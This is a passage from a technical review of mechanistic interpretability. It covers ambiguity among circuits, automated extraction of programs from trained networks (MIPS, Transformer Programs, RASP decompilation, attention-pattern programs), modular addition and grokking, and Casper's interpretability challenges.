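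| *A* only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| *B* only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Three of the four circuits pass. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both nodes but doesn't distinguish *A* from *B*, because they have identical roles in the network.

Intervening on single nodes resolves the ambiguity. Suppose *X* is 0 and a researcher sets *B* to 1. The network now returns 1, but the circuit that keeps only *A* still returns 0, so it is wrong about what happens inside the network. The same test on *A* rules out the circuit that keeps only *B*. That leaves the circuit with both nodes, which the preference for small circuits had ruled out. The ambiguity in this case came from requiring too little of an explanation. All three circuits are enough to produce the behaviour, but only one also predicts what the network would do after any change to a single node.

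Ties are harder to break when the candidate circuits are the same size. The 2026 sequence *Which Circuit is it?* describes experiments on small networks trained to compute logical functions such as XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The main network had two hidden layers. A network like this with two neurons in each hidden layer has only ten connections, so a computer can try all 1,024 ways to keep some and delete the rest. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs. Some of them had the same number of connections, so choosing the smallest did not single one out.

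The experimenters then compared the two leading candidates in increasingly demanding ways:

1. They added noise to the inputs and tried inputs far outside the usual range, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1). Neither test clearly separated the two.
2. They changed activations inside the circuits. One candidate followed the full network slightly more closely. However, extreme changes to neurons *outside* the circuits altered the network's behaviour, so both candidates had left out something that could matter.
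3. They ran the network on two different inputs and moved activations from one run to the other, either inside the candidate circuit or in the rest of the network. One candidate now scored highest on two of the four measures, while on the other two several circuits had perfect scores.

That gave them a preferred set of neurons, but not a single circuit, because several ways of connecting those neurons still had identical scores. Training also affected the results. In another network, trained without noise, one subcircuit handled noisy inputs better and a different one handled unusual inputs better, so the choice depended on which test the experimenters considered more important.

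These results count against any claim to have found *the* circuit for a behaviour after checking only inputs and outputs. They are weaker evidence about how bad the problem is in large networks. A large network has many more parts from which to build alternative circuits, but it also has to get far more than four inputs right, and each extra input can rule out some of the alternatives.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, which studies real models, also offers some evidence that a behaviour can have more than one sufficient group of neurons. It reports finding rival groups often when the model is uncertain and less often when it is confident. If that holds up, ambiguity may be less of a problem for tasks such as recalling a well-known fact than for borderline decisions. But some decisions that matter for safety, such as whether to help with a doubtful request, may well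 be borderline.

Several explanations of the same network can all be true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations cannot be unique, because each one depends on how much detail it leaves out. For example, "it returns the larger number" and "it adds the excess of *a* over *b* to *b*" are both true of the two-neuron network, but the second is more detailed. "It adds half the distance to half the sum" conflicts with the second description because it makes a different, false claim about the same intermediate steps.

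Two circuits can also have different parts but do the same thing, much as two copies of a program can sit in different places in memory. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work in which structurally different circuits implemented the same computation. It tested whether this explained the variation among its own circuits and found that it did not, because they were not functionally interchangeable. This is the more worrying result for anyone using an explanation as evidence that a model is safe, since reasonable researchers who analysed the model differently could reach conclusions that really conflict.

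### What has changed since 2023

Casper's evidence that translating code is difficult came from sources published between 1999 and 2020. Language models have since become much better at it, so one of his three comparisons now supports his argument less.

A language model can translate source code one piece at a time because the code usually has named variables and is already divided into functions and files. This doesn't show that translating a network's weights is easy, since someone has to find the variables in the weights first.

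Testing an explanatory program also differs from testing translated code. A programmer can run translated code and check whether it behaves like the original. Testing is in one respect even easier with a network, because researchers can run it on any input to get the output the program should produce. But matching outputs is not enough for an explanation, so the tests must also include interventions on activations, and researchers must specify which activation corresponds to which variable in the program.

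Progress in translating code suggests that writing the program may no longer be the main obstacle. If a researcher could supply the variables and a good test of the intermediate steps, a language model might well be able to write the program, and researchers have begun to use language models to write explanatory programs for parts of networks. Finding the variables and testing the steps are now more likely to be the hard part. Casper's comparison with program synthesis is therefore a less useful guide to the difficulty than it was in 2023, when it was reasonable to think that someone would first have to invent a powerful new synthesis tool.

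### How much people can do by hand

The commenter on Casper's sixth post wanted human labour to grow more slowly than any polynomial in the network's size. That target covers only the work that people do, so a method could meet it and still be useless if the computer's work grew exponentially. A practical method therefore has to satisfy both this target and the separate constraint set by the complexity results.

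People have to read explanations as well as find them, which also makes the target stricter than it may seem. Suppose a computer could explain a model with 100 billion weights perfectly, using one line of readable code for every thousand weights. The explanation would be 100 million lines long, and someone who read 1,000 lines a day would need about 270 years to finish it. If the explanation grows in proportion to the network, so does the labour of reading it, and the method misses the target even if a computer does all the searching.

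People therefore can't meet the target by reading the whole explanation. They could have a computer search it for the answer to a particular question, such as whether any part of the model responds to a suspicious phrase. They could also read a short summary, but they would need some assurance that it hadn't left out the dangerous part. Either way, they would be trusting automated checks on an explanation that nobody had read in full. Software engineers already do something similar with programs too large for any one person to read. They rely on tests, which they can write because they know what the software is supposed to do. Researchers would need tests that can expose a false account of a network's intermediate steps, and they would have to write those tests without knowing the true account.

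## Can programs be extracted from trained networks automatically?

Software can now extract working programs from some trained networks without a person guessing the algorithm first. This has worked on whole networks only when they were small and their tasks were simple. For larger language models, researchers have programs that imitate one part of what attention heads do. Casper thought interpretability could become practical only if researchers automated hypothesis generation, which these methods attempt to do.

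### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, which stands for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. It starts from input-output examples and returns a Python program. To get there, it trains a recurrent network on the examples and then works out how the network does the task. In one of the tasks, the network adds two binary numbers, reading one pair of bits at a time from the lowest digit upwards. The steps are:

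1. **Train a network.** MIPS trains larger and larger networks, five times at each size, until one gets every test example right. It then searches for the smallest network that still does.
2. **Simplify the weights.** Many sets of weights produce identical behaviour, because a change to how the hidden state stores information can be cancelled by a change to how later weights read it. MIPS uses this freedom to choose simpler weights, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
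3. **Find discrete states.** MIPS records the hidden state at every step of every example. For binary addition, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can encode two bits, so MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling them 00, 01, 10 and 11, and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program.
4. **Build a finite state machine.** This is a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input.
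5. **Fit formulas.** MIPS looks for the shortest formula that reproduces each column of the table.
6. **Write the program.** It inserts the formulas into a Python template that loops over the inputs.

For addition, the two bits turned out to be the digit to output and the carry. Both depend only on how many of three bits are 1, namely the old carry and the two input bits:

| Number of 1s | Output digit | New carry |
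|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS found that the output digit is the XOR of the two input bits and the current carry, and that the new carry is 1 when these three bits add up to more than 1. To add 3 and 1, the program reads 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, lowest digit first. The first two pairs each give 0 and carry 1, and the third gives 1. Written highest digit first, the answer is 100, which is binary for 4. This is the addition method children learn at school, in base 2. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any binary numbers correctly, including ones the network was never tested on.

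MIPS builds the program from the network's hidden states, so the program's variables correspond to something inside the network. This isn't guaranteed when a program is synthesised from examples alone.

Tasks with whole numbers need a different way of finding the states. Suppose a hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS infers that the network stores the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, multiplied by 1.5 and shifted by 0.2. When the network stores several numbers, the states form a grid, usually skewed and with points missing, and MIPS reconstructs it in a similar way.

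Simplifying a network's weights can determine whether the extracted program helps a person understand the network. For example, one network learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without simplification, MIPS produced a program full of lines like "next_a = −b + c + 190". With simplification, it produced a program that stored the last five numbers and added them.

### What MIPS could and couldn't solve

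Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS and GPT-4 Turbo on 62 tasks. MIPS solved 32 and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. Thirteen tasks were solved only by MIPS, 11 only by GPT-4 Turbo, and 19 by neither. Language models have become much better at writing code since this comparison was made in January 2024. The comparison was also uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo saw a single pair of ten-item lists and had three attempts, whereas the networks MIPS used were trained for at least 10,000 steps on 4,096 examples each.

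The 32 solved tasks are more useful as a measure of how often extraction works under good conditions, and it still failed about half the time. Michaud and colleagues dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so each remaining task had a network that made no errors on the test examples. MIPS also used the smallest such network it could find. Sixteen of the remaining tasks needed only one number in the hidden state, and the most demanding needed 81.

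Noise was one main cause of failure. A few wrong entries in the table of states are enough to stop MIPS finding a formula, though a person looking at the same table could often see the right one. The other main cause was that some networks did not use discrete states. Networks that had to report the most frequent number so far stored information in continuous quantities, so there were no clusters to label.

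MIPS also failed to extract a program for tracking the largest number seen so far, which extends the running example from earlier sections to a list, though GPT-4 Turbo solved this task. The formula solver may be part of the reason MIPS failed, because it tried only formulas of up to six symbols and had no operation for taking the larger of two numbers. The reader who objected to Casper's fifth post had made the more general point that how hard a program is to find depends on the language.

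Some steps would also become impractical for bigger networks. Labelling four clusters takes 24 attempts, but eight clusters take 40,320 and sixteen take about 2 × 10¹³. At a million attempts a second, labelling sixteen clusters would take eight months, even though they encode only four bits. A better labelling method might avoid this problem. MIPS also relies on training the network itself, which seems harder to change, and interpretability researchers usually have to explain networks that somebody else trained for another purpose.

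### Transformers built to be readable

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. *Select* compares positions in a sequence and marks the pairs that satisfy a rule, as an attention head does. *Aggregate* combines the values at the marked positions. Other operations work on one position at a time, as an MLP does. To count how often each letter occurs in "abbc", a RASP program takes each position, marks every position with the same letter, and counts the marks, which gives 1, 2, 2, 1.

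Tracr is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, which shows that a transformer can carry out any RASP program. Interpretability works in the opposite direction, from network to program. Tracr's networks are useful for testing interpretability tools because researchers already know which program each network runs. But they differ from trained networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that they use only hard attention, which is all-or-nothing, and often have more layers than they need. A tool that recovers the program from a Tracr network may still fail on a network that learned the same task.

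Friedman and colleagues wanted to get programs out of transformers that had learned from data. They made this possible by restricting what the transformer could learn:

- The residual stream keeps each variable in its own slot, so later components can read one without disturbing another.
- An attention head reads particular variables and follows a fixed rule about which value to look for. It copies from the nearest position that matches, although some heads count matches instead.
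- An MLP is a lookup table with a small number of inputs.

Training normally changes weights a little at a time, which doesn't suit all-or-nothing choices such as which variable a head uses. Early in training, a head can therefore use a mixture of variables. Training gradually sharpens the mixture and finally keeps only the most likely choice. A converter then rewrites each component as Python code, producing a program that behaves the same way as the final network.

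The resulting *Transformer Programs* scored above 99 per cent on five of seven algorithmic tasks, with inputs of at most 16 tokens and usually at most 8. They were often more complex than a person would make them. A human-written RASP program can sort a list with two layers and one attention head, but the best learned program had three layers with eight heads each. A smaller learned sorting program still had about 300 lines, some of them rules of thumb. For example, one head checked whether the list contained a 1 or a 4. If it found a 1, the program was more likely to put a 1 in one of the first two places, and if it found a 4, to put a 4 in the third to sixth.

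The method also worked on one fairly realistic task, labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. The Transformer Program scored 76.1 on a combined measure of precision and completeness, against 70.5 for a standard transformer. Researchers could trace some of its decisions, such as being more likely to label a word as a place if the previous word was "at" or "in". Friedman and colleagues describe such a program as a collection of separately readable features rather than a single algorithm.

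On algorithmic tasks with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, the programs fell behind standard transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, because for many of the tasks they could write by hand a perfect Transformer Program that training failed to find.

### When readable code is still hard to understand

High scores on these tasks can be misleading. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine tasks and checked whether complete answers were right, as well as individual tokens. The best programs for some tasks got most tokens right but few complete answers:

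| Task | Tokens correct | Complete answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count each value | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reverse a list | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Rank values by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Add two numbers | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Even the counting program, which had a perfect score, made a mistake. When the input was seven copies of the number 4, it answered six. Because the program was readable, Lee and colleagues could see that it had counted to seven correctly but had no label for seven among its possible answers, since none of its training examples had needed one. They added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, all of which then gave the right answer on all 335,922 possible inputs. This is a good example of interpretability leading to a repair, but the repair could be confirmed as complete only because the task was small enough to test every input.

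The program for ranking values by frequency was much harder to understand. Given the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should return 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. The code showed that one component had correctly counted four 4s. Before the program used that count, the number 3 scored 15.9 for second place and the number 4 scored 15.8. The program then gave the count the wrong weight, lowering the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, so 4 took second place.

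That explains one error on one input. The whole program had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and Lee and colleagues did not recover the algorithm it used for ranking. After they changed the training data and used a larger model, the new program returned 4, 1, 1 for the same list, again because a correct count had the wrong effect. Converting a network into code doesn't necessarily make it understandable, because although anyone can follow a single line, the algorithm depends on how thousands of lines interact.

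Some of the difficulty comes from forcing the network to make discrete choices. Partway through training on addition, one network that was still using mixtures got 90.5 per cent of complete answers right, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2 per cent right. The network had evidently relied on the mixtures in ways the discrete version couldn't reproduce. Training for longer helped, but the final network reached only 56.1 per cent.

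This method does not work on deployed language models, because they were not trained under such restrictions. Using it would require training a new, restricted model and accepting any loss in performance.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

A *decompiler* turns machine code back into source code. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method that converts transformers trained in the standard way into programs in a variant of RASP.

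Their method starts by rewriting the whole network as a program. Information can take many routes through a transformer, since each head can use the output of any earlier component. The method gives each route its own variable and, where it can, expresses the variable in terms of tokens and positions, which people can read. Transformers rescale their activations before each component by an amount that depends on the activations themselves. The program gives exactly the same outputs as the network, provided the method can replace this with a fixed rescaling.

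The exact program is far too long to read, because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. The exact program for one transformer, which had four layers with four heads each and had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, was 16,201,616 lines long. The method then removes every part the program can do without, much as in an ablation study. It starts by removing large groups of lines, so it doesn't have to write out all 16 million. Finally, it tries to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations, such as "find the same token" or "find the previous position".

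The program for finding the most frequent character was reduced to three lines. It calculates each character's share of the string and uses the shares as scores, so the most common character scores highest. The program from a one-layer transformer trained on the same task was also reduced, from 56 lines to three equivalent to these.

Another short program came from a transformer trained to sort numbers. At each step, it writes the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it starts with the smallest, 4, and then writes 9, 10 and 15. This is much neater than the rules of thumb in the Transformer Program for sorting, even though nobody restricted this network to make it readable.

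Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the network, at every position that matters, on at least 90 per cent of inputs. They trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150:

| Type of task | Tasks | Model still worked on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11 | 8 | 8 |
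| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The method failed on all six tasks where even the best model could not handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the networks and not to the method, arguing that a model that breaks down on longer inputs probably isn't running a short, general program. That is plausible, but the method also failed on five of the formal languages where the model handled longer inputs well, because it couldn't replace the rescaling step with a fixed one.

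They also tried a weaker requirement on six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones: a program only had to match the model on short inputs. They found such programs for three of the six, but these programs no longer matched the models on longer inputs, so they could not be used to explain why the models failed there. This limits the method's use for safety, since the networks people most want to explain are often the ones that behave badly in unfamiliar situations.

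The results are more encouraging about whether a network has one explanation or many. Huang and colleagues trained ten models to find the most frequent character, starting each from different random weights. After pruning, the ten models had seven different circuits, but all ten gave the same program. The circuits did the same computation in different parts of the network. Other tasks gave less agreement. For example, nine decompiled models that copied a string backwards had five different circuits and four different programs.

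These models were all small, with one to four layers, one to four heads per layer, and activations 16 to 256 numbers wide. With GPT-2's standard design, the largest would have about three million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as a small modern language model. Each had learned only one task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, which has to learn grammar, facts about the world and much else. They think language models may contain short programs for particular tasks, but they have not tested this.

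### Programs that predict where an attention head looks

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, worked with real language models but had a much more modest goal. For each token in a text, an attention head assigns weights that add up to 1 across the tokens it can attend to. These weights are the head's *attention pattern*. They wanted a Python program that could predict this pattern from the text alone.

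Hayes and colleagues ran four models on simple stories and recorded what every attention head attended to. For each head, they gave another language model a summary of the head's strongest connections and asked it to write a program that would reproduce them. That model could revise each program once, after seeing where the program did best and worst. This produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in the four models, for about $150. Proposing hypotheses, which Casper considered the hard job, cost about nine cents per head.

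To judge the programs, they used an overlap score. At each place in the pattern, it takes the smaller and the larger of the real weight and the predicted weight, and then divides the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones:

overlap = Σ min(real, predicted) / Σ max(real, predicted)

Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on one token and 0.3 on another, and the program predicts 1 and 0. The smaller values for each token, 0.7 and 0, add up to 0.7, and the larger values, 1 and 0.3, add up to 1.3, so the score is 0.7 / 1.3, or 0.54. The measure is fairly strict, because misplacing 30 per cent of the attention lowers the score by nearly half.

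Hayes and colleagues then matched each head with the best-fitting program in the collection. The average score was 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 per cent for TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, and 79 per cent for Llama-3B. A program that scores 69 per cent misplaces about 18 per cent of a head's attention, and one that scores 79 per cent misplaces about 12 per cent. An appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 (61 per cent) and TinyLlama (67 per cent). The programs fitted the fourth model, BERT, much less well. BERT's heads can attend to both earlier and later tokens, which may make their patterns harder to predict.

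A program that predicts an attention pattern well could still miss what matters about it. To test this, Hayes and colleagues replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs, starting with the highest-scoring heads. They then measured *perplexity*, or how badly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 10 is as bad as guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Replacing 25 per cent of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average, which would take a perplexity of 10 to 11.6. Models also answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before with 30 to 40 per cent of their heads replaced. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can almost completely capture what those heads do.

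### How much the attention programs explain

That conclusion is too strong, mainly because many of the best-fitted heads do very little. A substantial share of GPT-2's heads attend mostly to the first token of the text, whatever it is, and one line of code can predict this pattern. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1 even when it has no useful information to move, so the weight often goes to the first token, which researchers call an *attention sink*.

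A high overlap score is also easy to get for such a head. Suppose a head puts 90 per cent of its attention on the first token and spreads the rest over words that matter. A program that always predicts the first token misses everything the head contributes, yet it scores 0.9 / 1.1, or 82 per cent, which is above the average for Llama-3B.

If a head does nothing, replacing it with a program should be as harmless as deleting it. On the multiple-choice questions, replacing heads had nearly the same effect as deleting them, up to about half the heads in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The questions therefore provide little evidence that the programs captured what those heads do. Each set had only 200 questions, so chance could easily shift a score by three or four percentage points and hide a small difference.

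Perplexity is a more sensitive test, and the programs did better on it. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs did less damage than deleting them at every level Hayes and colleagues tried. In TinyLlama, replacing and deleting did equal damage for roughly the first quarter of the heads, after which replacing did less. When the researchers gave each head a program of the wrong type, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. This confirms that a wrong pattern can do great harm, but a program that avoids this harm isn't necessarily a good explanation.

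Oddly, the program written for a head was rarely the one that fitted it best. A program written for some other head did better for 96 per cent of heads in GPT-2 and almost all of them in TinyLlama. The programs written for TinyLlama's heads scored only 28 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for the best program in the collection for each head. So the language model that wrote the programs was not very good at working out what a given head did. The method succeeded by producing a large collection of plausible patterns and searching it for a match. That is a good way to find a hypothesis, but the results suggest that many of the matches reflect a few very common patterns rather than each head's particular function.

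Even a perfect program would explain only part of a head. An attention pattern shows where a head gets information from, but not what information it moves or what later components do with it. In the experiments, the original weights still handled both, and the MLPs were unchanged. In GPT-2's design, the weights that determine attention patterns make up about a sixth of each layer, so those in a quarter of the heads make up about 4 per cent of the layers' weights.

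The programs could also use existing software for analysing grammar. A program that uses such software to find the subject of a sentence may correctly predict that the head will attend to it, but this doesn't explain how the language model identifies the subject. The model does that in earlier layers, which would need their own programs.

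## Do trained networks contain programs to be found?

Extracting a program from a network is worthwhile only if training has produced an algorithm much shorter than the list of weights. But a network could also do well by storing many examples and filling the gaps between them, much as someone could draw a contour map from scattered height measurements without knowing any geology. In that case, even an unlimited search would find no short program.

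### Addition on a circle

The best evidence that networks can learn real algorithms comes from modular addition. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

The network places the numbers at equal intervals around a circle, with 100 at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3 degrees. The two angles add up to 477.9 degrees. A full turn returns to the same point, so the sum wraps around to 117.9 degrees, the position of 37.

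The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, not as an angle, so it can't simply add the angles. It does the following instead:

1. **Look up both positions.** The embedding turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k*, the *frequency*, is how many times the numbers go round the circle in counting from 0 to 113.
2. **Multiply and combine.** The attention and MLP layers use two identities from school trigonometry to get the position of the sum:

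 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

 sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

3. **Score every possible answer *c*.** A third identity compares the position of the sum with the position of *c*:

 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because *a* + *b* − *c* is then 0 or 113, which makes the angle zero or a whole number of turns.

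One frequency would be enough if the network calculated perfectly, but neighbouring answers would have almost the same score. The network therefore uses several frequencies and adds up the scores. Suppose it used 1, 14 and 40. For 100 + 50, three of the candidates would score:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 14 | Frequency 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
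| 38 | 0.998 | 0.712 | −0.608 | 1.102 |
| 40 | 0.986 | −0.692 | 0.925 | 1.219 |

A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another. Researchers can see the sines and cosines in the embedding and the products in later layers, and ablations confirm that the answer depends on them. The network learned this method from training examples that gave only the sums.

### Grokking

The same network also changed its method during training. Researchers typically train on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113²) pairs of numbers and keep the rest for testing. The network soon memorises the answers to all the training pairs, but on the other pairs it does no better than chance, about one in 113. If training continues, its accuracy on the unseen pairs eventually jumps to nearly perfect over a few thousand steps. This delayed jump is called *grokking*, and Power and colleagues described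 it in 2022.

*Weight decay*, a training rule that keeps shrinking every weight a little, causes the change. The training examples can't explain it, because the memorised answers already fitted them. Storing thousands of answers separately takes larger weights than the trigonometric method, which reuses the same few operations for every pair, so weight decay favours the trigonometric method. The change is also more gradual than the jump in accuracy. The trigonometric method forms while the network still relies on its stored answers, and accuracy jumps only when those fade.

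Grokking shows that two networks can have the same architecture and both fit the training examples perfectly, even though only one contains an algorithm worth extracting. It also shows that training can turn a network without such an algorithm into one that has it, but not how often this happens in networks that do something more complicated than arithmetic.

### A second algorithm for the same sum

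Networks that learn an algorithm for modular addition don't all learn the same one. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the Clock and found that other networks used a different one, the Pizza. A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it begins by averaging the two positions. The midpoint of *a* and *b* is:

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)]

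The part in square brackets points at half the angle of the sum. If the factor in front is negative, the midpoint lies half a turn away from that direction. Doubling the angle solves both problems, because it turns half the sum into the sum and the half turn into a full turn, which leaves the direction unchanged.

This method works poorly when the factor in front is close to zero. At frequency 1, the numbers 0 and 56 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is only 1.4 per cent of the way from the centre to the edge. The direction is then hard to read, and the network has to rely on its other frequencies. Researchers can therefore tell the two methods apart by checking whether a network's scores depend on the difference between *a* and *b*, as they do in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network.

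Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or its random starting weights could determine which algorithm it learned. Some networks ran more than one algorithm at the same time.

### An image network with a secret rule

The researchers who studied modular addition chose that task themselves, but in the two challenges Casper set in February 2023, he chose the tasks. He trained each network on labels from a secret rule, and solvers had to find both the rule and how the network implemented it. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first challenge and part of the second. Each challenge took them about 24 working hours, plus a few days for tests and writing up.

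The first network labelled small pictures of handwritten digits as 0 or 1. It was a convolutional network, a common design for images, and it agreed with the secret rule on 95.58 per cent of test pictures. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn looked at a late layer with 200 neurons and found three groups:

- 48 neurons responded to pictures resembling one particular handwritten "1".
- 31 neurons responded to pictures resembling its negative, with black and white reversed.
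- 121 neurons did nothing useful.

If either of the first two groups responded strongly enough, the network gave the label 1. Otherwise it gave the label 0.

They then tested this account by switching off one group of neurons at a time. They first set the neurons to zero, which gave misleading results because zero was not the resting value for the group that detected the negative, so they switched each neuron to its lowest observed value instead. For pictures that resembled the negative, switching off the group that detected it reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while switching off the other group had little effect. The reverse held for pictures that resembled the "1". When they swapped all the activations that their account treated as interchangeable, 93 to 94 per cent of the network's labels stayed the same.

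Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, then revealed the rule. It compared each picture with one template image by adding up the differences in brightness, pixel by pixel. Pictures very near the template or very far from it got the label 1, and those in between got 0. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had written their version differently, as a sum of products, but the two are nearly the same. If *x* is a pixel's brightness in the picture, from 0 to 1, and the template's pixel *t* is either black (0) or white (1), then:

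Σ |*x* − *t*| = Σ *t* − 2 Σ *x*(*t* − ½)

The left side is Casper's distance. On the right, Σ *t* is the same for every picture, and Σ *x*(*t* − ½) is the similarity that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn calculated. A middle band of distances is therefore also a middle band of similarities. The match is slightly inexact because digit images contain some grey pixels.

Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. It is a slightly weaker win because he had published the template image as a hint, and somebody else found the rule without looking inside the network, by experimenting with its inputs. Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint.

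### A secret rule for pairs of numbers

The second network was a one-layer transformer, trained with much of the code from the modular addition work. It took two numbers, *x* and *y*, from 0 to 112 and returned a label of 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 pairs, and it got about 97 per cent of the other half right. His rule keeps a running total, which starts at zero:

| Step | *x* = 10, *y* = 50 | *x* = 39, *y* = 50 | *x* = 40, *y* = 50 |
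|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 if *x*² < 200√*y* | 100 < 1,414, so +3 | 1,521 > 1,414, so 0 | 1,600 > 1,414, so 0 |
| Subtract 2 if *y*² < 600√*x* | 2,500 > 1,897, so 0 | 2,500 < 3,747, so −2 | 2,500 < 3,795, so −2 |
| Round *x*^1.5 down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5 and add the result | 31 leaves 7, so +2 | 243 leaves 3, so −2 | 252 leaves 4, so −1 |
| Add 5.5 if *y* < 133 − *x* and the total is below −3 | Total is 5, so 0 | Total is −4, so +5.5 | Total is −3, so 0 |
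| Final total | 5 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Label (0 if the total is negative, otherwise 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If every pair is drawn as a black or white square on a grid, with a row for each *x*, the rule's first two steps produce curved edges. The third step depends only on *x* and varies erratically from one number to the next, so it produces irregular horizontal bars. Moving one row, from *x* = 39 to *x* = 40, changes the label at *y* = 50.

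### What the transformer had learned

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no such sequence of steps in the network. They began with attention, which they suspected was doing little. When they replaced each attention head's pattern with its average over all pairs, the network's accuracy fell from 98.6 to 92.7 per cent. Fixing the attention patterns made the network much easier to analyse, because the residual stream after the attention layer is then a constant plus one contribution from *x* and another from *y*.

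The stream was 128 numbers wide, but two directions in it contained nearly everything that mattered for the label. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn described each direction as a filter. A filter looks up one number for *x* and another for *y*, adds them, and checks whether the result is above a threshold. The MLP then combines the two filters with AND:

label is 1 if *f*₁(*x*) + *g*₁(*y*) > *t*₁ **and** *f*₂(*x*) + *g*₂(*y*) > *t*₂

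The functions *f*₁, *g*₁, *f*₂ and *g*₂ are each a list of 114 numbers, one for every token in the network's vocabulary. These 456 numbers and two thresholds reproduced 97.9 per cent of the labels given by the network with fixed attention, and 91.5 per cent of those given by the original network.

To test the account on the original network, they used causal scrubbing. If the label depends only on whether each filter is above its threshold, three kinds of swap should do no harm:

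- Replace the stream's values in the other 126 directions with values from a random pair.
- Replace a filter's value with any other value on the same side of the threshold.
- If one filter is below its threshold, replace the other filter's value with anything, because AND gives 0 either way.

With all these swaps made at once, the original network still scored 94.1 per cent. The write-up is inconsistent about whether this score measures agreement with Casper's rule or with the network's own labels before the swaps. Either way, two filters and an AND explain most, but not all, of what the later part of the network does.

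Even so, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could not recover Casper's rule. They argued that nobody could find it in the weights, because the network had never learned it. In their view, the network had memorised the training pairs in compressed form and labelled most other pairs by interpolation, inferring each label from nearby examples.

The scrubbing result supports the existence of the two filters, but it doesn't establish this last claim. The swaps begin after the lists have been used, so they can't show whether the entries are arbitrary or follow a formula. The embedding in the modular addition network is also a list with entries for every number, and a formula turned out to generate those entries. For Casper's network, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn looked at the lists and saw only loose trends, such as larger values of *y* pushing one filter upwards.

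### A different account of the same network

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* (2023) argues that the network contains a coherent algorithm. In Casper's picture, every row is all black, all white, or changes colour once or twice, so a row's pattern and the places where it changes are enough to reproduce it. The post suggests that the network builds these patterns from four simple operations, each pushing all or part of a row towards one label. For example, to produce the row 0, 1, 0, the network can push the whole row towards 1 and both ends more strongly towards 0.

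Four of the MLP's 1,024 neurons matched these operations well. When the analyst deleted the rest of the layer, the sum of these four neurons' effects agreed with the network's label on 98.7 per cent of pairs. The analyst chose the four deliberately, but also sorted all the most active neurons into similar groups.

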